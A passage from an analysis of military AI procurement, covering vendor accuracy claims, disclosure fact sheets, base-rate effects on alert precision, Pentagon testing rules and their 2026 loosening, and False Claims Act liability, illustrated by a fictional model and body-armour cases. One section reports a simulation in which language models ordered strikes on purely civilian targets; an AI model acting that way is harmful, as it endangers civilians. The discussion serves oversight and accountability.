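The experts' ridicule of the advertisement evidently did Scale little commercial harm. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose the company in March 2025 to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for AI-assisted military planning, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract to help sift data and support decisions, five times the size of its September 2025 deal (Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026)). Neither award proves that the advertisement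 persuaded anyone.

In February 2024, about nine months before it launched Defense Llama, Scale AI announced that it would develop benchmark tests for language models with the Pentagon's chief AI office. Scale may have handled both the tests and its own model honestly, but a buyer should still want someone else to run the tests on that model.

### What vendors disclose in fact sheets

Public buyers often ask vendors to fill in a standard questionnaire, which ought to be more informative than an advertisement. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this is true of the AI FactSheet, 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The vendors' products were civilian, such as chatbots for residents and tools for reviewing building permits.

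The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two reviewers independently scored on a three-point scale how much each one disclosed, then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. On performance, 21 sheets reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Vendors that gave numbers tended to leave out what they had tested on. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily repeat a test or compare two products. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time needed to write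 reports, which has the same weakness as the speed figures for Maven.

The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried that competitors would read their disclosures. Many had built their products on another company's model and could not describe training data they had never seen. Some buyers did not want technical detail either. A finance specialist in one city did not care about the programming and only wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

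The study measured how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true. The sample is small, all the vendors had chosen to take part, and the researchers worked closely with the coalition. The Pentagon can receive information in confidence, so vendors' fear of competitors should matter less there. The problem with other companies' models applies more directly to military sales, because a military integrator also depends on what the model's developer reveals. Kuehnert and colleagues only hypothesise that their findings extend to other disclosure schemes. They advise governments to use the sheets to start a conversation, and to judge quality through audits, pilots and tests.

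Developers' own documents seem to contain more about performance. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) reviewed ten model cards, along with guidelines and earlier studies, and found that developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability while neglecting topics such as explainability and user autonomy. Those omissions matter in targeting, where an officer may need to question or overrule a model's answer.

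### Whether claims change how far people rely on AI

The military experiments suggest that accuracy claims influence buyers or users, although the size of the effect is less clear. Without that influence, a false claim would do little harm and would be hard to call material.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer judged descriptions of AI systems with varying features, a conjoint design that lets the researcher estimate the effect of each feature. Officers trusted AI more when it had greater precision, some human control, a non-lethal purpose or international oversight. Like a buyer reading a brochure, they had only a description to judge. But the survey concerned strategic advice, and officers who report trusting a system may behave differently when they use it.

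Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured behaviour in a survey experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take part, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken an identical experiment earlier. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice varied in how much testing lay behind it, how confident it was and whether it was right.

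The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this but say they cannot prove it. The result is mildly encouraging for human review, although taking a 12-minute survey as a volunteer is very different from working in a targeting cell during a war.

The same paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when an automated aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that users of a very good system may be the least prepared for its rare mistakes. However, the finding concerns the accuracy people experienced, not the accuracy a seller advertised.

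A study excerpted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found that "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion to algorithms and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. A warning may therefore be more useful next to the output on the operator's screen than in a document that only the buying office reads.

None of these experiments presented a false sales claim to the people who buy military software. Even if one had, a court would want evidence about the particular buyer.

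### Why a true benchmark score can mislead

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI testing with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. They argue, rightly it seems, that a model's scores on puzzles or other generic tasks cannot establish its fitness for a job such as acquiring targets. They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That goes too far, because a buyer choosing between software and a tired analyst needs to compare the two, provided the comparison covers the kinds of mistakes each makes as well as the number.

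The most obvious problem with a general benchmark is its data. The fictional Larkspur scored its 92 per cent on English news articles, but intelligence reports may be fragmentary, badly translated or deliberately deceptive.

Benchmark conditions also differ from those in military use. A benchmark may supply the right document with each question, but software in a military system often has to find the document first. If it retrieves last year's report instead of yesterday's, the model can read the report correctly and still give the wrong location.

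Averages can hide the worst cases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models, with each model playing six countries over 14 turns. Gemini 2.5 ordered an average of 0.9 strikes on purely civilian targets per crisis, but about five sixths of its crises had none, and the others averaged more than five.

Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per crisis, and two thirds of its crises included at least one. If every country used its three actions per turn, each crisis contained 252 actions. A seller could then truthfully say that the model avoided purely civilian targets in more than 98 per cent of its actions. These were older, off-the-shelf models in an invented war, and they don't show how Defense Llama or a current military model would behave. But a seller could produce a similarly flattering average for a newer model.

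Safety engineers usually demand much lower failure rates than a typical benchmark score implies. Khlaaf and West reproduce a standard four-grade scale. The lowest grade allows a safety function to fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Larkspur's score of 92 per cent would earn only the lowest grade, even if the test had measured the right task.

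A benchmark score can also stop being accurate when the model changes. Mohamed, in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale AI post from November 2026, writes that models are "swapped every few months". Retraining a model for military use creates the same problem, because the developer's published scores may be for the ordinary version. Vincent reports that the Pentagon is deploying such "military-tuned" models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends making benchmarks tied to military missions a formal part of the Pentagon's testing. A seller that keeps quoting an old score without checking the new model could be accused of reckless disregard for the truth, which counts as knowledge under the False Claims Act.

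Users also have to adjust to a new model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes operators learning by trial and error which of Claude's outputs needed a second look. Kahn, who worked on the West Point study, told the magazine that the risk of automation bias might rise slightly early in the switch from Claude. Operators may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

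### When 95 per cent accuracy means 28 per cent of alerts are right

Even a relevant, up-to-date score can mislead if real targets are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95 per cent of everything else (its specificity). It could be a computer-vision model looking at vehicles, or a language model searching reports for signs of missile launchers. It examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets.

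| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other objects | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alerts, or about 28 per cent, are correct. The detector is still 95 per cent accurate overall because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate.

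The share of a detector's alerts that are correct depends heavily on the mix of objects in the seller's test. If the seller had used 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, the same detector would have produced 4,750 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. In the field, the different mix of objects would lower that share to 28 per cent, even though the detector itself was no worse.

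The detector could still be useful as a first filter if analysts carefully check every alert, because it reduces 10,000 objects to 680 and misses only 10 targets. It becomes dangerous when an officer assumes that each alert has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

| Sales sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "When our detector flags a target, it is right 95 per cent of the time." | False under these conditions. The figure is 28 per cent. |
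| "Our detector is 95 per cent accurate." | True, but misleading to someone deciding whether to act on an alert. |
| "Our detector finds 95 per cent of real targets." | True, but it leaves out the 490 false alarms. |
| "Where 2 per cent of objects are targets, it finds 95 per cent of them, and about 28 per cent of its alerts are right." | Accurate, and useful to an officer. |

The first sentence would be the easiest to challenge in court because it is a statement of fact that a test can disprove. The second is harder because the buyer would have to show that a literally true number misled it about something important. The seller might also reply that it did not know how rare targets would be, which often only the military knows.

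The Pentagon can tell bidders what proportion of objects to expect to be targets and set a minimum share of alerts that must be correct. If 2 per cent of objects are targets and the detector finds 95 per cent of them, it would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for 95 per cent of its alerts to be correct. That is roughly 10 false alarms per 10,000 objects, compared with 490 at 95 per cent specificity. A seller would need many more trials to prove a false-alarm rate that low.

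## The Pentagon's tests for AI systems and the 2026 push for speed

The Pentagon has its own professional testers, who could run those extra trials instead of relying on the vendor's claims. Their written rules for AI are demanding, but the main manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes large language models. Since 2025, the department's leaders have also cut the testing office and ordered faster deployment.

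### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing comes first. Engineers check whether a system meets its specifications and fix what they can. They often work for the contractor, alongside government staff. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for AI. The department office responsible for it admits in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively.

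GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether weapons, equipment or munitions are effective and suitable for "typical military users" in combat. A language model could pass a developmental test by extracting coordinates correctly, then fail an operational test because tired analysts give it the wrong report or accept all its answers.

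According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, the law also bars contractor employees who worked on a system from running its operational tests, and the Pentagon cannot meet the requirement with modelling, simulation or a review of programme paperwork alone. A vendor's benchmark score or demonstration would not qualify either, because it lacks typical users and realistic conditions.

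The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the senior official for this work. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take concerns straight to the defense secretary, and may only advise on developmental testing. The office monitors all operational testing in the department, but its role is strongest in "major defense acquisition programs", which either meet a statutory definition based largely on cost or are designated by the Director. The Director could therefore designate a targeting platform as a major program.

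The law enforces testing mainly by limiting production. The pre-2011 wording on CounselStack barred a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it had completed initial operational testing, and the current statute keeps that rule in substance. This works for aircraft, because the Pentagon can buy a few and test them before deciding whether to buy hundreds. Software has no comparable stage, because once a model is running on a classified network, giving it to another 10,000 users costs little and requires no production decision.

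### What the AI testing manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adapts operational testing to AI. Its most useful rule for checking a vendor's claims requires testers to keep an independent test set that the developer never sees. This set must have no examples in common with the data the developer uses to train and tune the model, or with the test set the developer shares with the government. It must also represent real operations, include unfamiliar material and allow for erroneous inputs. A good score on this set is much better evidence than a vendor's "internal testing", because the developer could not prepare the model for it.

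Testers then evaluate the model inside the larger system, with its users. They measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, and whether users notice when it misbehaves. The test plan must include a model card describing capabilities and limits, along with measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The detector in the previous section had 95 per cent recall but only 28 per cent precision, so a test report that followed these rules would have shown that most of its alerts were wrong.

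Under the manual, testers should also help programme managers secure access in their contracts to the developer's training data, trained models and methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. Commercial AI companies guard these closely. It would be useful to know whether any of the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with them includes such access.

The manual's first section excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", with a promise to add them when test procedures mature. Testers may still test language models, and the Pentagon's general rules on operational testing still apply, but there is no required method for the models that most need one. The glossary nevertheless defines "hallucination", an invented or unfaithful answer, and test plans have to allow for it. In August 2026, 20 months after the manual took effect, *AI and the Risks of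 Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) said that Pentagon policy had not kept up with how much frontier models' reliability varies by task.

### Why "decision support" may escape the weapons rules

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no exception for generative AI, but it applies only to weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets an operator has selected. Both must go through rigorous, realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses, and changes made after the first operational test require further testing.

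Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

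Whether the Maven Smart System falls under the directive is arguable. Semi-autonomous weapons include weapon systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected targets, which is close to what Maven does. But the directive exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven is software that passes an operator's decision to somebody else's weapon. The Pentagon would probably call it decision support rather than a weapon system. That distinction might make little practical difference to an officer approving a strike, but it may determine whether realistic testing is mandatory.

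Software sold as a service is not automatically exempt, because the manual's parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers "systems and services" acquired through the department's main acquisition system. The manual assigns duties to a programme manager and a test agency, but a command that adds a model to an existing subscription may have no manager for that model and no test plan to put it in. A prototype agreement can also give officers a model before a formal programme exists. Congress has exempted programmes on the Pentagon's special software pathway from "major" status, whatever they cost, unless a senior acquisition official directs otherwise. The Director may therefore have to designate such a programme to bring it under closer oversight.

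### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He expected this to save more than $300 million a year and described the functions he was cutting as redundant or not required by law. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the Director's office is the one that does not answer to the people buying the weapons. With half the staff, it will probably review fewer tests or review them less closely.

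Congress moved the other way that December. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), orders the Pentagon to build a standard framework for assessing AI models, and it makes no exception for generative AI. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and documentation requirements. The act sets four deadlines:

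- A team led by the chief digital and AI officer had to be in place by 1 June 2026.
- The Pentagon must name lead organisations for different AI applications by 1 January 2027.
- The team must finish the framework by 1 June 2027.
- The Pentagon must assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies. The assessment requirement is weaker than the rules for many medical devices, which regulators can keep off the market until they have reviewed the evidence. Section 1533 lets the Pentagon use a system before assessing it and does not specify what happens if the result is poor. Congress gets a briefing on progress, but nothing is released to the public.

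The same act also has narrower provisions that, according to the legal website Lawfare, increase congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and require the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. Those standards could matter for targeting because much of the work of finding a target is intelligence analysis.

Three weeks after the act became law, the Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. It directs the chief digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

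The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials "must eliminate blockers". Hegseth seems to regard testing policy as one of the obstacles, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the phrase could also mean clearing obstacles to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. It could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09, which are department policy, but not the operational testing statutes or section 1533.

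Hegseth's strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, usage and "mission impact", along with continuous field experiments and feedback within days. It also orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, but sets no minimum accuracy for any task.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record, an established programme with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year in September. This should help with testing, because a formal programme has a manager who can be held to a test plan. It would not automatically make Maven a major programme under the Director's oversight, and it does not bring Maven's language models under the AI testing manual.

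A House subcommittee's May draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, could close some of these gaps. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, which is almost exactly the category that Directive 3000.09 leaves in doubt. The updated policies would have to cover testing, approval, auditability and "rapid revalidation". The draft would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

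The full committee approved its bill in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the final act will keep the subcommittee's language on decision support.

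### The case for speed, and the critics' reply

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which the side that learns fastest wins. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the effort, added that the department had historically not used AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

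There is also a good safety argument for speed, though the memo only hints at it when it calls new models "smarter and more robust every day". If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, keeping the old one in use during six months of testing means six months of avoidable mistakes. Field experiments with real users can also find problems that a long laboratory programme would miss. Slowly testing a model that the Pentagon is about to replace would waste money.

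Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of old barriers was overdue, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or lawyers. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance, which includes making sure AI is reliable, as one of four pillars. It did not say which office was responsible or direct any money to the work, and it repeated the demand to deploy new models within about a month.

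They also report that the department missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of the strategy's leading projects and has not publicly stated the projects' status. This is a fair criticism of a strategy that relies on deadlines, although a late demonstration is weak evidence of whether the software works.

Kane and Chaudhry's prediction that operators will learn to distrust and bypass poorly tested models is less convincing, because Maven's user numbers kept growing through a war. Officers seem at least as likely to trust the output too much, a danger Kane and Chaudhry also raise. To show how much reliability varies by task, they cite a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so its figures are of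 little use for judging current models.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) writes that security approval to run software on a service's network routinely takes three to six months, so the 30-day target cannot be met unless that process changes. The Barrier Removal Board can deal with individual delays but does not create a standing route for approving new models.

Courtney also found that the armed services have no joint standard for how much test evidence is enough. Each sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and thresholds, and none has to accept another's results. Duplicated tests waste time, so a common standard could make approvals faster and more rigorous. It would also give courts a benchmark for judging a seller's claims.

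### What the government has published about language models

No operational test of a language model on a targeting task appears to have been published. The Pentagon may have run such tests and classified the results. Two pieces of government work on planning come closest, but neither establishes how reliable a model is in the field.

In COA-GPT, an experiment published in 2024, Army Research Laboratory scientists had GPT-4 models propose courses of action for a battle in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II. They let a human planner correct the proposals, then compared the results with those of reinforcement-learning programs trained on the same scenario. The language models produced sound plans much faster. This was a useful proof of concept, but it covered a single scenario in a game with known rules, which is very different from a war.

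In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of battle-management experiments called DASH, in which companies' software and human teams proposed solutions to the same kinds of tactical problem. It reported that 97 per cent of the recommendations from the best-performing software were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams' solutions. The gap is large, and unlike most of the Maven figures it concerns quality as well as speed. However, it is unclear how much of the software relied on language models. Picking the best performer after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well it performs, so a buyer would want to see the same product repeat the result on new problems.

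### How many trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose a tester wants to confirm that a system is 99 per cent reliable. The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the system succeeds with probability R on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a reliability of only R would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

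Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

For R = 0.99 the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For R = 0.999 it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995.

| Reliability claimed | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 |
| 95 per cent | 59 |
| 98 per cent | 149 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |

Showing that a system's failure rate is a tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. A test can still support a claimed success rate after a single failure, but it needs more trials. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 473 trials to support a rate of 99 per cent.

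In a sales demonstration, the fictional Larkspur found a missile launcher in all twelve reports its seller showed it. Under the formula, that result would have supported a reliability of about 78 per cent if the reports had been chosen at random. The seller's staff chose them, however, so the demonstration does not support any reliability figure.

Testers of language models can easily mistake related trials for independent ones. If they reword one report 299 times, a model that misreads an unusual place name in one version will probably misread it in the others. Testers need reports that differ in the ways real reports differ, including source, subject, length and quality.

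Software can score 2,995 document questions in an afternoon, so large samples are realistic for a narrow job such as extracting coordinates. If a trial that involves people takes a planning team one hour, 299 trials would take about seven and a half 40-hour weeks, and 2,995 would take about 75. One team could not finish the smaller test within Hegseth's 30 days, though two teams working on nothing else could only just do it.

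A sensible plan would use automated tests to measure the model's accuracy and a smaller number of human trials to see whether officers catch its mistakes. The tester would still have to repeat the work for each important task. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent accuracy in extracting coordinates in three languages takes 897 error-free trials.

Even 99.9 per cent reliability would leave about 13 errors among the Iran war's 13,000 targets.

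### Why an update or a new theatre can void the result

These figures describe one version of a system doing one task on material like that in the test. An update can raise a model's average score while making it worse at a task it used to do well. Suppose Larkspur passes its 299 trials, the developer releases a new version a month later, and the testers have time for only 30 more trials, all successful. Taken alone, those 30 trials support a reliability of about 90 per cent for the new version.

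If a model has changed only slightly since it was tested, the earlier result still has some value. But the tester needs a reason to think the result still applies, and with a commercial model only the developer may know what changed. An integrator can cause the same problem without changing the model, by rewriting the standing instructions or replacing the document search tool. If a developer releases four versions a year, fully retesting all four at the 99 per cent level takes almost 1,200 trials per task.

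In a new theatre, a model will meet different data. A model tested on Persian reports about the Gulf might do worse on Korean ones, and a different enemy will use different decoys. The proportion of real targets may also differ, which changes what share of a detector's alerts are correct.

The Pentagon's rules account for these problems in the systems they cover. Test plans under the AI manual must identify what will trigger new tests, and testers must watch for drift in the data. No equally clear rule covers language models used for decision support. The safest course for a buyer is to write the model version, the task and the operating conditions into the contract next to the accuracy figure, and to require a new test when any of them changes.

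### How test records help or hurt a fraud case

A test can show whether a claim was false. Suppose the seller claims that Larkspur extracts correct coordinates from 98 per cent of Persian reports, but when government testers try it on 500 reports that the developer has never seen, it gets 60 wrong, an accuracy of 88 per cent. A model that was 98 per cent accurate would make about 10 mistakes and would have almost no chance of making 60 or more. The result is strong evidence that the claim was false, provided the testers used the version and the kind of report that the seller was describing.

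The government's result of 88 per cent is much weaker evidence that the seller knew its claim was false, because the seller may have honestly believed its own test. The government would want an internal document showing that the seller had also measured 88 per cent, or proof that the seller received the government's result and kept quoting 98. The second kind of proof can also help the seller if officials kept paying after they saw the result, as an ignored warning would.

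If nobody ran the Pentagon's test, the only accuracy figures come from the vendor. After a bad strike, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model misread a report, the report was out of date, or an officer asked the wrong question. Without a record of how often the model normally made such mistakes, one wrong answer proves very little about a claim of 98 per cent accuracy, because that claim allows for two errors in every hundred answers.

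The January strategy adds to the difficulty. A seller could argue that the Pentagon was not paying for accuracy, since it made delivery within 30 days a primary purchasing criterion and set no accuracy threshold. This argument would be fairly strong against a case based on a brochure. It would be weak if the contract contained an accuracy figure, because a specific term is better evidence of what the buyer wanted than a general memo. The government could also reply that a buyer with no time to test has to rely more heavily on the seller's word. A seller who quoted 98 per cent without any test to support it may have been reckless regardless of what the Pentagon did.

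Preserving the evidence is a separate problem. A useful record includes the model version, its settings and instructions, the documents it received and the answers it gave. Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the mistake, because language models can give different answers to the same question. A developer that runs its model as a cloud service may also retire a version before an investigation begins. An expert witness could then test only the successor, and the seller would rightly object that it was a different product. To avoid this, the Pentagon can require developers to keep old versions available for some years.

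## Body armour and highway guardrails: how the False Claims Act treats false safety claims

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers billed the Union army for worthless and nonexistent goods. It is still the main federal law against cheating the government on a purchase, and the government and whistleblowers have used it against sellers of safety equipment. The cases most useful for thinking about AI concern bulletproof vests and highway guardrails. Companies in the vest cases paid more than $130 million. In the guardrail case, an appeals court threw out a $663 million judgment because officials kept paying for the product after hearing the accusation.

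### The four elements, applied to an invented sale

A plaintiff has to prove a claim for payment, falsity, knowledge and materiality. Suppose the developer of a fictional model called Larkspur bids for a two-year, $40 million contract to extract coordinates from intelligence reports. The company states in its bid that Larkspur gets 98 per cent of reports right in both English and Persian, and the contract makes that figure a requirement. A month before the bid, the company's engineers measured 81 per cent accuracy on Persian reports and sent the sales director a memo with the result. The company wins the contract and sends the Pentagon 24 monthly invoices.

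Each invoice is a claim, because the U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines a claim as any request for federal money or property. A false brochure that never led to a bill would not normally create liability under the section. The section also covers anyone who "causes" another person to present a false claim. If Larkspur's developer had sold the model to an integrator who innocently repeated the 98 per cent figure and billed the Pentagon, the developer could still be liable. In this respect the Act is broader than a warranty claim.

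Falsity is complicated because the invoices may be accurate, charging the agreed fee for a licence that the company did supply. The government's most natural answer is fraudulent inducement, the theory that a lie told to win a contract makes every invoice sent under it a false claim. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this in 1943, when it held contractors liable for invoices on public works contracts that they had won by rigging their bids.

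A half-truth can also make a bill false. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), which lawyers call *Escobar*. A 17-year-old, Yarushka Rivera, died after a seizure while under the care of a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents alleged that only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid under codes for specific services, such as family therapy. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the goods or services but omits a violation that makes the description misleading. The Court gave the example of a land seller who mentions two planned roads near a plot but omits a third that might cut through it.

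A bid that gave only Larkspur's English score would be a similar half-truth, since the buyer needs the Persian score too. An invoice for "coordinate extraction in English and Persian, to contract standard" would also be one. An invoice that said only "software licence, March" might not be, because *Escobar* left open whether a bare request for payment implies that the seller has met its obligations. Forecasts are harder to challenge: if the bid had said that the company expected Larkspur to reach 98 per cent within a year, the government would have to show that the company did not honestly expect it.

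Knowledge under the Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, and the government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. Knowledge depends on the seller's own state of mind. In the Supreme Court case *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of reporting their full retail prices as "usual and customary" while offering customers discounts. The pharmacies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Court unanimously rejected this defence, holding that if the pharmacies thought their claims were false, it did not matter what someone else might have believed.

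The same false sentence in Larkspur's bid could therefore lead to different results:

| What happened before the bid | Likely finding |
|---|---|
| Engineers measured 81 per cent and told the sales director. | Actual knowledge |
| The sales director suspected a problem and told the engineers not to test Persian until after the bid. | Deliberate ignorance |
| An engineer warned that Larkspur often confused Persian place names. Nobody tested it, and the bid said 98 per cent anyway. | Reckless disregard |
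| A careful test gave 98 per cent, but the test reports turned out to be too easy. | Probably an honest mistake, which leaves only a contract claim |

The *SuperValu* ruling is useful against AI vendors because "accuracy" can be defined in many ways. A lawyer could later find a way of scoring Larkspur that made the 98 per cent claim true, perhaps by counting any location within 50 kilometres as correct. That would not help the company if nobody there had that method in mind when it bid.

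Knowledge is harder to prove if the engineers knew the real figure but the people who wrote the bid did not. In a 2010 suit against the contractor SAIC, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a plaintiff cannot establish knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew. The government could still argue that the bid writers were reckless if they suspected a problem and quoted a number without asking the company's testers.

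Under the statute, a false statement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence payment. In *Escobar* the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding". The government cannot make a trivial rule material by labelling it a condition of payment, and the Court gave the example of a requirement that contractors use American-made staplers. But a seller cannot escape liability just because the government failed to spell out something obvious, such as that the guns it orders must shoot. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the seller violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

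A requirement that coordinates for strike planning be correct is much more like a requirement that guns shoot than a requirement that staplers be American-made. The government would have an even stronger case if it had refused to pay another vendor that missed a similar figure. Its case would be much weaker if Pentagon testers had measured 81 per cent in the third month and the department had then paid the other 21 invoices without complaint.

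### Zylon: what the vest makers knew

Zylon is a strong, light fibre that a Japanese company, Toyobo, sold for use in bulletproof vests. In a 2018 press release, *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, the Justice Department alleges that Toyobo knew from at least 2001 that Zylon decayed quickly in ordinary heat and humidity, which made the vests unfit for use. It also alleges that Toyobo kept marketing the fibre for vests and published data that understated the problem.

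Second Chance Body Armor, a Michigan company, was one of the main vest makers. Its vests carried a five-year warranty, so the fibre's strength over time was central to what customers were buying. In July 2002 its chief executive, Richard Davis, sent the board a memo describing two options. The company could carry on as though nothing were wrong until a customer was killed or wounded or someone else exposed the problem, or it could act at once and warn customers. The company kept selling the vests, and the memo is very clear evidence that it knew of the problem.

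In June 2003, bullets penetrated Zylon vests worn by a police officer in California, who died, and another in Pennsylvania, who survived. Second Chance recalled some of its vests later that year. According to the government, Toyobo responded with a public relations campaign to persuade other manufacturers to keep selling Zylon vests. *Zylon case settled* (2011) recounts that Second Chance eventually recalled all its Zylon vests and went bankrupt. A competitor, Armor Holdings, recalled its own in early 2005.

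In August 2005 the National Institute of Justice, the federal agency that certifies police body armour, published the results of tests on 103 used Zylon vests. Sixty of them let through at least one bullet of a kind they were certified to stop. The agency then withdrew certification from every vest containing Zylon. The designs had passed when new, but these tests used vests that officers had worn. A developer's benchmark differs from an operational test in roughly the same way.

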